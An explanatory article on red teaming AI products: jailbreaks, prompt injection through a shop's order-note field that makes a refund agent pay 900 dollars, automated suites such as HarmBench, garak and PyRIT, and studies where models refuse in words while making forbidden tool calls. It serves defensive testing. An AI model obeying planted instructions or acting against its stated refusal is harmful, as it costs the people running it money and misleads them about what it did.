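# Red teaming AI products: automated jailbreak suites, product-specific testing and regression cases

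## What red teaming an AI product means

Red teaming an AI product means attacking it in an organised way to find out how it fails while there is still time to fix it. The product may be a chatbot, a coding tool or an agent (a program that lets a language model take actions such as sending emails or paying out money). The red team usually works for the product's maker, as employees or contractors. Its members write requests that the product should refuse, plant misleading text where the product will read it, and look for features that are harmless alone but harmful in combination.

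Official definitions of AI red teaming are broad. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes structured testing that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. Much ordinary quality testing would fit this description. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI had a similarly broad definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, pointed out that testers under the order did not necessarily have to play the attacker, which is the main purpose of red teaming in computer security.

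### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using red teams to assess the security of classified systems. Commercial security firms later adopted the practice. Their red teams break into a client's network as a real intruder would, then report how they got in.

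Red teaming of language models began in earnest in 2022, with two different approaches. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write test questions for another, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to pick out the offensive replies. This method found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a single large chatbot. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, instead used 324 paid crowdworkers, who held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks collected, an early hint that some people are much more productive at this than others, or at least much keener.

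The term "red teaming" reached the public in August 2023, when thousands of visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models. Challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worried that the event had narrowed the term to mean typing clever prompts. An attacker can also steal a model or extract private data through other software the model connects to. CSET's concern is fair, and it matters more for products than for bare models because a product includes a lot of other software.

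### The model, the system and a shop that gives refunds

The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The system is the whole product around it: the developer's instructions at the start of every conversation (the system prompt), the input and output filters, the data it can read, the tools it can use and the permissions on those tools. One model can be used in thousands of systems. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a red team has to attack the model and the conventional software together, because real attackers go for the weakest point in either.

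For example, an online shop might run an AI agent called the refund assistant. It chats with customers, looks up their orders, and reads the notes customers attach to them. It is allowed to issue refunds of up to 100 dollars, and anything larger should go to a member of staff.

Suppose a red team testing a shop's AI assistant finds two failures. In one, a tester posing as a customer asks how to make something dangerous. The assistant refuses, but gives the instructions when the tester rewords the request. Any product built on the same model might fail the same way, and someone who had never heard of the shop could have found the problem by testing the model alone.

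The other failure costs the shop money. A tester places an order and writes an instruction to the assistant in the note field. When the assistant later opens the order to answer a routine question, it refunds 900 dollars. This failure is specific to this product because it requires a note field that strangers can fill in, a model that reads it, and a tool that moves money. It also requires a design mistake. The 100-dollar limit appears only in the system prompt, and the payment software accepts any amount. A limit in the payment software would have stopped the refund whatever the model produced. Sinha and colleagues point out that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts, and that individually safe parts can interact to make an unsafe one.

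### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Getting dangerous instructions out of the assistant is a jailbreak. The user supplies input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. The 900-dollar refund is a prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in data that the system reads, such as a note, an email or a web page, to make it act against the wishes of its user or of the business that runs it. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people constantly confuse the two.

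The term "prompt injection" can be confusing because it covers two kinds of attack. In NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, prompt injection is "direct" when the user types the overriding instructions and "indirect" when a third party plants them in the data. A jailbreak is a type of direct attack. The customer note involves indirect prompt injection, where the user is often the victim.

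The attack works because a language model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the note as one stretch of text, and nothing in that format guarantees that the model will treat the note as data rather than instructions. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command.

Newer models still have this problem. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents through data the agents read. The agents ran on 13 leading models, and attackers succeeded at least once against each, though far more often against some than others.

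### Who is attacking, and who decides that the attack worked

Before attacking anything, a red team needs a threat model, which states who might attack, with what access and effort, and why. For the refund assistant, one threat model is a customer who wants money and will spend an evening trying to get it. This customer has an ordinary account, can chat and write notes, and cannot see the shop's code. Another threat model is a prankster who wants an embarrassing screenshot. The two require different tests. NIST classifies attackers partly by what they control, and the customer has two of the capabilities it lists: query access (the ability to send the model messages) and resource control (the ability to change material the model will read). An attacker who can alter the model itself is much more powerful, and is probably not the one most shops should start with.

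*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme Microsoft's red team uses to record the system under test, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that lets those techniques work and the impact. The actor need not be hostile, because an ordinary customer who accidentally sees someone else's order history has also found a failure.

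After the attack, a judge has to decide whether it succeeded. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. For the 900-dollar refund, it can be a line of code that reads the payment log. It should read the log rather than the chat, because the assistant may send the customer a polite reply while the money leaves the account.

Judging text is harder. A rule that searches replies for refusal phrases will count a joke as a successful attack, because the joke contains none. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on identical replies. On 520 replies from one model, one judge counted 1.9% of the attacks as successful and another counted 7.7%.

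That decision can have large consequences. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a method of jailbreaking Fable 5, and described the evidence as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the government's report, thought the testers had only got the model to help repair insecure code, which is what defenders want from it. Both sides knew roughly what the model had produced but disagreed about whether it was a failure. Willison collected the statements from the dispute.

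The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, though some studies count attempts instead, which changes the figure. The pass rate is the share of test cases on which the system behaved acceptably, and those cases may include ordinary requests. If the shop's red team achieves 6 of its 40 attack goals, the attack success rate is 15%. If the test set also includes 60 legitimate refund requests and the assistant handles 57 correctly, it has passed 34 attacks and 57 ordinary cases out of 100, so the pass rate is 91%. Neither rate shows whether the 900-dollar refund was among the six successful attacks.

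### The same attack can fail today and work tomorrow

Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so a tester who sends the same message twice may get a refusal and then an answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at zero the model should, in principle, always choose the most likely word. Ganguli and colleagues used this randomness in 2022 by showing their crowdworkers two replies at every turn, which gave each attack twice as many chances to produce a harmful reply.

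Lowering the temperature helps, but it does not make a model's replies fully consistent. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), replies flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature zero. A single run misclassified 7.6% of the prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero.

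The arithmetic is short. Suppose that one particular attack works with probability p each time somebody runs it, and that the runs don't affect one another. The chance that it fails once is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of seeing it work at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, a tester who tries the attack once has a 5% chance of catching the problem. Twenty tries raise that to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, which still leaves a 36% chance that the tester sees no failures and reports no problem. A 95% chance of catching it requires 59 tries.

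If a malicious note works one time in a thousand, a red team that tries it twenty times will almost certainly miss the failure. But if the shop's customers submit a thousand such notes in total, there is a 63% chance that at least one results in a payout.

The formula applies to one attack at a time, and applying it to an average goes badly wrong. In an experiment that CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes, staff tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. On single attempts the average success rate was 57%. If every case had carried that same 57% chance, 25 attempts would have brought success to practically 100%. It rose to 80%. The cases had different chances, and some hardly ever gave way however often the staff repeated them. (In the extreme, if half of all cases always succeed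 and half never do, the average stays at 50% forever.)

The assumption that runs don't affect one another also fails once the attacker learns from them. A person who reads each refusal and changes the next message in response is making an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to the particular system or defence. This may work much better than the formula predicts for simple repetition.

### Three views of what to rely on

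A finding is a failure that the red team has reproduced, described and rated for severity. The team can then store the finding as a regression case, a repeatable test with a stated correct behaviour, and rerun it whenever the system changes. For the customer note, the correct behaviour might be that no refund above 100 dollars is paid and the order goes to a member of staff.

Practitioners emphasize different methods. Some rely on standard automated suites because they test many cases consistently and with little effort. These suites are reusable sets of harmful requests, attack methods and scoring rules that run against any model or system without a person in each exchange. Others insist on product-specific testing, designed around what one deployed system can do, for whom, and what could go wrong, because a general suite doesn't account for features such as a shop's note field or refund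 tool. Still others stress that every confirmed failure must become a regression case, because the average pass rate can stay high even when an old failure returns.

Most practitioners combine these methods. NIST lists broad automated assessments alongside expert red teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Majumdar and colleagues want teams to track each issue until it is fixed, then check that the fix has not introduced new problems. Practitioners disagree about what each method can prove, especially how well a clean result predicts resistance to future attackers.

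## The case for standard automated test suites

The first argument for standard suites is that human testers are expensive and inconsistent. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, list the usual complaints about manual red teaming: it needs skilled people and a lot of planning, it is too slow to repeat often, and people miss things. A company that edits its assistant's instructions every week can't book a red team that often, but it can run an automated suite every night, with the same attacks in the same form each time.

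Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) complained in *garak* that results depended entirely on the tester's skill and creativity. Red teamers were learning much of their craft from Twitter and Discord, and nobody could easily repeat anyone else's work. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, for example, a small minority of crowdworkers produced most of the attacks. A company that happened to hire two of the less productive testers might get a clean report and learn very little from it.

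Automated suites also make large-scale testing practical. Bullwinkel and colleagues value such testing partly because it lets a team estimate how likely a failure is. If an attack that rarely works must be tried 59 times to show up reliably, testing 200 such attacks takes 11,800 conversations. A computer can run that many overnight, but it is too many for a tester to type by hand.

A fixed test also makes results comparable. If two teams attack two models in their own ways and report success rates of 4% and 9%, the difference may come from the teams. Using the same requests, attacks and judge for both models means that any difference probably comes from the models.

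### HarmBench

Before 2024, published attack results rarely allowed such comparisons. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier papers on automated red teaming had used at least nine different test setups, which made it impossible to tell which attack was strongest. Some of the differences looked trivial, such as how long a reply the target model could write before it was judged, but that choice alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench was an attempt to standardize these choices. The models it tested are long out of date, but newer suites still have much the same design.

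HarmBench starts with a list of 510 harmful behaviours, things a model should not do for anyone. The researchers gathered the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, had GPT-4 merge them into a summary, and wrote the behaviours by hand using that summary as a guide. Two hundred are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background information, and 110 come with an image. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation.

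Much of the work on HarmBench went into excluding unsuitable requests. The researchers removed or rewrote requests that usually have a legitimate purpose. A request for encryption code, for example, may come from a ransomware gang but far more often comes from an ordinary developer, so a model that answers it hasn't failed. The researchers also wanted requests where a model would add something to what a search engine already offers. To check this, one researcher tried to answer 20 requests from each of three lists using Google. The searches answered 55% and 50% of the requests from two older lists, but none of the HarmBench requests that come with background text.

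The test itself has three steps:

1. An attack method takes each behaviour and produces test cases, which are messages meant to get the model to carry it out.
2. The target model replies to each test case with up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It always picks the likeliest next token, which takes most of the chance out of the reply.
3. A judge marks each reply 1 if the model did what the behaviour describes, or clearly tried to, and 0 if it did not.

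For a behaviour y and test cases x₁ to x_N, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the target's reply to test case i and c is the judge's mark. If an attack method writes ten test cases for one behaviour and the judge marks three replies with a 1, the rate is 30%. Always picking the likeliest token makes the test repeatable, but it also makes the test less like real use, where replies vary.

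The judge for most behaviours is a smaller language model, Llama 2 13B, which the researchers trained for the job and checked against replies that people had labelled. They also tried judges on awkward cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies anyway, and found that many of the judges in earlier papers failed. An attempt counts as a success for the attacker even if the answer is wrong. Otherwise a model could look safe because it was incompetent. (Judges still make mistakes, and these matter most when two models score close together.)

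Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every model did badly against at least one attack, but no attack worked well against all of them. This is a good argument for a broad suite, because a developer learns very little from seeing one kind of attack fail.

Size made no difference to robustness within six model families, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed widely between families, which suggests that training matters more than size. The researchers also trained a small model against a constantly updated pool of attacks from one method. That method succeeded 5.9% of the time against their model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which is the same size. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently from those used in training.

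### The attacks inside a suite

Most attacks in these suites belong to one of four families. The simplest is fixed prompts, which have already been written, often by users who posted them online. The suite fills in the harmful request and sends them to the model. They cost almost nothing to run, but model developers can read them too, so a good result may only mean that the developer has already defended against those particular prompts.

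Automatic rewording changes a request's form but keeps its aim. A program may paraphrase, translate or encode the request, or a second language model may rewrite it after each refusal.

Optimisation treats the attack as a search problem, in which a program makes small changes to a message and keeps the ones that make a compliant reply more likely. The strongest versions need access to the model's internals, so testers run them on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then try the resulting messages on closed models. The search is slow. One optimiser in HarmBench took 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce a single test case for a small model, so 400 test cases would take more than five days.

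Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation, usually with an attacking model that bases each message on the previous reply. Many suites leave these attacks out. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) criticises HarmBench and other widely used benchmarks because they are single-turn by design and so understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. Cisco sells AI security products, but its description of the benchmarks is fair.

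Suites can also combine known techniques at random, which works better than one might expect. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranks four leading models that it tested under identical conditions. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares jailbreaks that experts assembled with ones that a program assembled blindly from the same pool of techniques.

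The experts did better than blind search against every model. But on the two weakest models, Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the two approaches followed nearly the same order across ten combinations of model and subject, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). Blind search underestimated how weak the safeguards were, but it found where they were weak, which is still quite useful to a developer deciding what to fix first.

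### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Three open-source tools show how much of this work a team can now automate. garak, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, sends prepared attacks to a model or application whose address the user supplies, then uses detectors to score the replies. *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the page for version 0.18.0, lists more than 190 probes, each of which tests for one kind of weakness. Optional "buffs" paraphrase, translate or encode the prompts before garak sends them. The report gives a failure rate for each probe.

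People can run a scanner with very little expertise. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, writes for a developer whose security team has asked whether the company chatbot can be jailbroken, and who doesn't know the term. By default, however, garak collects only five replies to each prompt, so an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 23% chance of appearing. Some detectors only search for particular words, and Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector catches only a single known problem.

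PyRIT, from Microsoft's red team, leaves more of the decisions to the tester. The tester picks a set of goals, an attack strategy, a target and a scoring method, and PyRIT runs and records the conversations. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page for version 1.2.1 describes a command-line scanner, a browser interface for working by hand, and a Python framework for building custom attacks. PyRIT can also operate a complete application through a web browser, as a customer would.

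The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) praises PyRIT's automated multi-turn attacks, scoring and logs. It also found that PyRIT does not natively model an agent's state, authorisation or tool use, so any roles and permissions in a test are simulated. In the refund example, PyRIT could record the assistant announcing a 900-dollar refund, but the shop would have to write its own code to check whether the refund was paid.

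Promptfoo is aimed at developers who are about to release an application. They describe the application in a configuration file, and Promptfoo generates attacks and runs them as part of the release pipeline, the series of automatic checks a code change goes through before it reaches the product. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* includes a nightly red-team scan. For ordinary tests, it gives one example rule that blocks a release if the pass rate falls below 95% and another that blocks it after any failure. With 100 test cases, the 95% rule allows a release even if any five fail.

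*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security consultancy NVISO, describes a Promptfoo run against an application's access controls, the rules for who may see or change what. The application passed 93.33% of the cases. NVISO still advises people to review such results by hand.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo to build it into Frontier, its platform for business agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open source, and said more than 350,000 developers used it. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide now recommends Promptfoo and also offers large customers a managed service. A company that sells models therefore owns a popular tool for attacking them, though this is less worrying than it might be because the code is open and outsiders can inspect the tests.

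The tools increasingly overlap. garak has probes for agents, PyRIT has a scanner, and according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, PyRIT 1.0.0 added techniques from garak in July 2026. A rival product goes further. According to its makers' paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), users describe a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report.

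### The newest suites

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, present the latest suite from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. They put 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, to eight open-weight systems. Then they disguised the same requests with known jailbreak techniques and tried again. The drop in the share of safe replies is the "resilience gap":

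resilience gap = safe replies without attack − safe replies under attack

On average, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% across the 11 attacks in the results. The paired design is better than a success rate alone because it separates what the jailbreak added from what the model would have answered anyway.

The three smaller systems, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average counts each system equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that these systems may be robust, may have misunderstood the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The contrast with HarmBench's finding on size is weaker than it looks, because HarmBench compared sizes within a model family, and eight systems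 are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training.

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret, partly so that developers can't tune their models to the test. HarmBench published its list of 510 behaviours and relied on a rule against tuning on 410 of them. Secrecy protects the score better, but a developer whose model fails can't see exactly what went wrong.

Suites for agents need a target in which the agent can act, because an agent's failures are actions. AgentDojo (2024) simulates banking, Slack, travel and office environments. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), it pairs an ordinary user task with a malicious task planted in the data, then checks the tool calls and the environment's final state to see whether the attack worked. The paper ran all four environments on 13 models from six providers. The survey *LLM agents security duality*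 (2026) covers ASB, a suite that attacks agents at several points, including their instructions, tools and memory, across ten scenarios. *AgentRedBench* (2026) focuses on agents connected to business software and generates its attacks during testing, whereas the earlier suite InjecAgent used fixed templates.

Language coverage is patchier. MLCommons offers its general safety benchmark in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. *TukaBench* (2026) covers English and seven African languages, and its results show that translated tests are useful because an attack's success rate can vary by language. Under one attack that mixes languages, the success rate against the old model GPT-3.5-Turbo ranged from 16.3% in Chichewa to 40.8% in Swahili. Against GPT-5.2, it stayed between 8.4% and 12.8% in all six languages compared.

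### Comparing models on cyber misuse

In September 2026, the data company Scale AI tested six models with a standard set of 1,849 prompts, as described in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). The prompts, all written by people, covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the replies and counted a violation when a reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

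The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1% (at most 18 prompts). An earlier comparison of eight judges found that judges can disagree by a factor of four on identical replies. An error of that size would still leave a wide gap between 1% and 44%, but it could easily reorder two models at 12% and 15%.

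Oathout and colleagues also count excessive refusal as a failure, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. For example, people defending a network normally use a port scanner to find its open doors, and refusing to explain one only sends them elsewhere. To test for this, the team writes four versions of a prompt on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

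These prompts were single messages, and Scale recommends also testing models as coding agents that write and run code, with cyber experts judging the results. Still, a company choosing a model can use such figures before it has a product of its own to test.

### What a suite covers and what it leaves out

Once the product exists, a scan that finds no violations becomes harder to interpret. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GreyZone* that the agent may have resisted the attacks, or the tool may never have reached the weak spot. Their benchmark tests the tools themselves with 46 scenarios in ten real open-source applications, including a shop, a bank and an email assistant. In one scenario, the attacker is a seller who can post a product review and tries to make a buyer's agent email the buyer's account and order details to the seller. A program checks the outgoing mail for real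 customer data.

Zhou and colleagues have connected four tools, including PyRIT and Promptfoo, but so far report only two preliminary case studies, both with Promptfoo, so there is no ranking of the tools yet. Their setup is still informative. For every scenario, they had to specify what the application must protect, what the attacker can access and what evidence would prove a breach, information that a suite designed to run against any product can't contain.

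Srivastava and colleagues argue that attacks unrelated to banking can produce a misleading success rate for a banking chatbot. They therefore propose reporting separate rates for attacks inside and outside the product's field.

The table applies this to the refund assistant.

| Area | What a standard suite covers | What this means for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Known harms | A general list, such as weapons, cybercrime and hate | Can catch the dangerous instructions it gave after a rewording |
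| Known techniques | Fixed prompts, rewording, optimisation and sometimes conversations | Tries tricks that a customer could copy from the internet |
| Languages | Those the suite's authors chose, often only English | May miss languages that the shop's customers use |
| Refusal | Whether the system declines harmful requests, and sometimes whether it answers legitimate ones | Does not show whether it turns down valid refunds |
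| The product's rules | Nothing | No test case mentions the 100-dollar limit |
| Its data | Nothing, or invented data | No attack goes into the order-note field |
| Its tools | Nothing, or simulated tools | Nobody checks the payment log |
| Its permissions | Nothing, or simulated permissions | The payment software's missing limit stays hidden |
| Its users | A generic attacker | No test imitates a customer who wants money and has an evening to spare |

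If the shop runs garak on the assistant's chat window, the scan has a good chance of finding the dangerous instructions, and the shop can repeat it after every change. The scan will not find the 900-dollar refund, because it sends all its messages through the chat, while that attack arrives through an order note.

An agent suite would be a closer test. If the same model makes unauthorised payments in AgentDojo's simulated bank, the shop has good reason to worry about its own payments. The suite still wouldn't reveal that strangers can write in the shop's note field or that its payment software accepts any amount. A developer would first have to study the shop to learn this, but could then add both details to a Promptfoo configuration, have a script read the payment log, and run the attack a thousand times overnight with little extra effort.

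## The case for testing the product itself

The first reason to test the product itself is that the same failure can do more harm in one product than in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one language model that works as a creative writing assistant in one product and summarises patient records in another. An invented detail may improve a story but could lead to the wrong treatment if it appears in a patient's record.

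"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" draws on the work of Microsoft's own red team, which ran more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Some of the products were bare models, and others were assistants, plugins and applications that used a model. The paper recommends starting with the damage someone could do through the product, then working back to the attacks that would cause it. A shop with a refund assistant would start from "we pay out money we don't owe" and ask who could cause that. The tester would then have to ask what the assistant reads before it pays, which leads fairly quickly to the order notes.

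Products that share a model can also have different weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, testers got an application to reveal its internal functions, planted instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. The attack wouldn't work on a product without internal functions or private data. Knowing the system also helps a team decide which tests to skip. A small model that can't decode an encoded message won't follow harmful instructions inside it, so testing it with encoded attacks is probably a waste of time.

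### Red teaming and benchmarking

One of the eight lessons in Microsoft's account is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, and that no single set of tests suits every setting. HarmBench's behaviours, for instance, came from AI companies' usage policies, so the benchmark was unlikely to include a harm that no company had thought to prohibit.

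Microsoft's team, for example, wanted to know whether a persuasive model could run scams. They jailbroke one, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so it could talk with a victim. They didn't measure how many people would fall for the scam, but this proof of concept gave them a basis for designing a test.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as red teaming. Anyone who runs HarmBench is deliberately trying to make a model fail, which qualifies under most definitions. The more important claim is that a good score on a fixed list is weak evidence about harms that aren't on the list. Partner teams at Microsoft still run the standard benchmark datasets, and the red team's findings can go into new ones.

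### Recording a failure

Microsoft's scheme for recording failures would describe the 900-dollar refund like this:

- **System:** the assistant, the order database and the payment software.
- **Actor:** a customer who wants money.
- **Techniques:** prompt injection through an order note. (Where possible, Microsoft takes the names of techniques from MITRE's public catalogues of attack methods.)
- **Weakness:** the model obeys text in notes, and the payment software accepts any amount.
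- **Impact:** the shop loses 900 dollars.

It helps to report the technique and the weakness separately. Developers who hear only about the technique may block that particular wording in notes, and the next customer will word it differently. If they also hear about the weakness, they know to look at the payment software.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it, yet most research assumes an attacker. Their view seems right, if only because most products have far more ordinary users than attackers.

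### Three failures outside a jailbreak suite

One of Microsoft's cases involved a service that used generative AI to process videos. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, that had a known type of flaw. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A model that refused every harmful request in HarmBench wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the attack didn't depend on how the model responded to requests.

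In another case, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing a user in distress who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or talked about self-harm. Such users aren't trying to get around a rule, and a curt refusal could harm them, but a judge that checks only for forbidden content would mark it as safe. Microsoft was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. The draft guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harm to the user by severity.

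The team also tested an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender, generated 50 images from each prompt, and labelled the people by hand. They needed many images because a single image can't show bias. If the generator chose men and women with equal probability, 50 pictures of a secretary would include fewer than 18 women or more than 32 only about 3% of the time, so a count outside that range would be good evidence of bias. The published case includes four of the images but no totals, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how biased the generator was. Once someone has thought of this test, a program could easily run it every night.

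Microsoft chose these cases, and its account doesn't include how many of the team's findings a standard suite would also have caught. The cases show that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

### The same model, alone and inside an agent

*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by attacking gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both alone and inside an agent. The researchers started with 38 HarmBench requests that the model refused when asked plainly. A second model then rewrote the requests over four rounds, based on the replies, and succeeded on 15 of them (39%).

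Next, the researchers built a sales analyst for an online shop out of six cooperating agents, all using the same model, with tools such as web search and a program for running code. The agents made 29 calls to the model to answer four ordinary queries, and the researchers inserted the 15 successful prompts at each call. The prompts worked 57% of the time on average when they arrived as a user's message and 40% when they arrived as a tool's output. Success rates at individual calls ranged from 13% to 87%, depending on what the agent was doing at the time.

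The 57% isn't comparable with the earlier 39%, because it covers only prompts that had already succeeded against the model once. The two figures therefore don't show that the agent was weaker than the model.

Wicaksono and colleagues also report "agentic-only" vulnerabilities. They took 15 of the 23 requests that had failed against the bare model and attacked again inside the agent, with five rounds of rewriting. On average, 46% of these attacks succeeded at points where the agent was using a tool, and 37% elsewhere. The evidence for agentic-only vulnerabilities is weaker than these rates suggest, because the researchers picked requests that had failed under one set of attacks and didn't try a second set on the bare model. If all 38 requests had been equally hard, a second set would have been expected to break about 39% of them. They surely weren't equally hard, so some of the effect is probably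 real, but it's difficult to say how much. The successful prompts also lost 50–80% of their effectiveness when the researchers replayed them, which suggests that luck played a part. The comparison between tool use and other points is sounder, though it comes from one invented product.

Dou and Yang (2026) avoided the selection problem in *AJAR* by running the same 200 HarmBench requests against a small Llama model with and without tools. They used three multi-turn attacks. Tools raised one attack's success rate from 51% to 56%, but lowered the others from 91% to 78% and from 76% to 55.5%. The attack that improved succeeded on 42 requests that had failed without tools, but failed on 32 that had succeeded without them. Dou and Yang suspect that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up on which some attacks depend. A text-only test can therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous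 than it is.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Most HarmBench requests are for harmful text, but a shop with an agent worries more about harmful actions. In *Mind the GAP* (a different paper with a similar title), Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then tried to make the models misuse them. One automatic check was for forbidden tool calls, and another was for a refusal in the final reply.

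Over 17,420 runs, every model sometimes refused in words and made the forbidden call anyway. Even when the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of attacks. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases. Some of these cases may be fairly innocent, since a model might open a record and then refuse to share its contents. But if the call issues a refund, the money has already been sent when the model refuses.

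The wording of the system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the cautious prompt and 16% with the encouraging one. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that varied least, differed by 21 points. Newer models have since replaced both, but the result still strongly supports testing the product itself, because each company writes its own system prompt and a score measured under another company's prompt could be badly wrong.

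Differences between the models are harder to interpret. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21–33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs, which accounts for most of its higher score. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models did badly, with only 11–24% free of forbidden calls.

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues followed this up with five open-weight models. They wrote each harmful request in matching versions, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools, and counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat. With ordinary tool prompts, 10% to 52% of those requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and Command R 7B refused 67%, so a chat test would give them similar scores. But Qwen3-14B made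 unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 10% for Command R 7B.

Again, part of the gap comes from how often the models use tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions also named particular tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the changed wording. They found that an internal signal associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring the signal stopped some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

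### One model in different products

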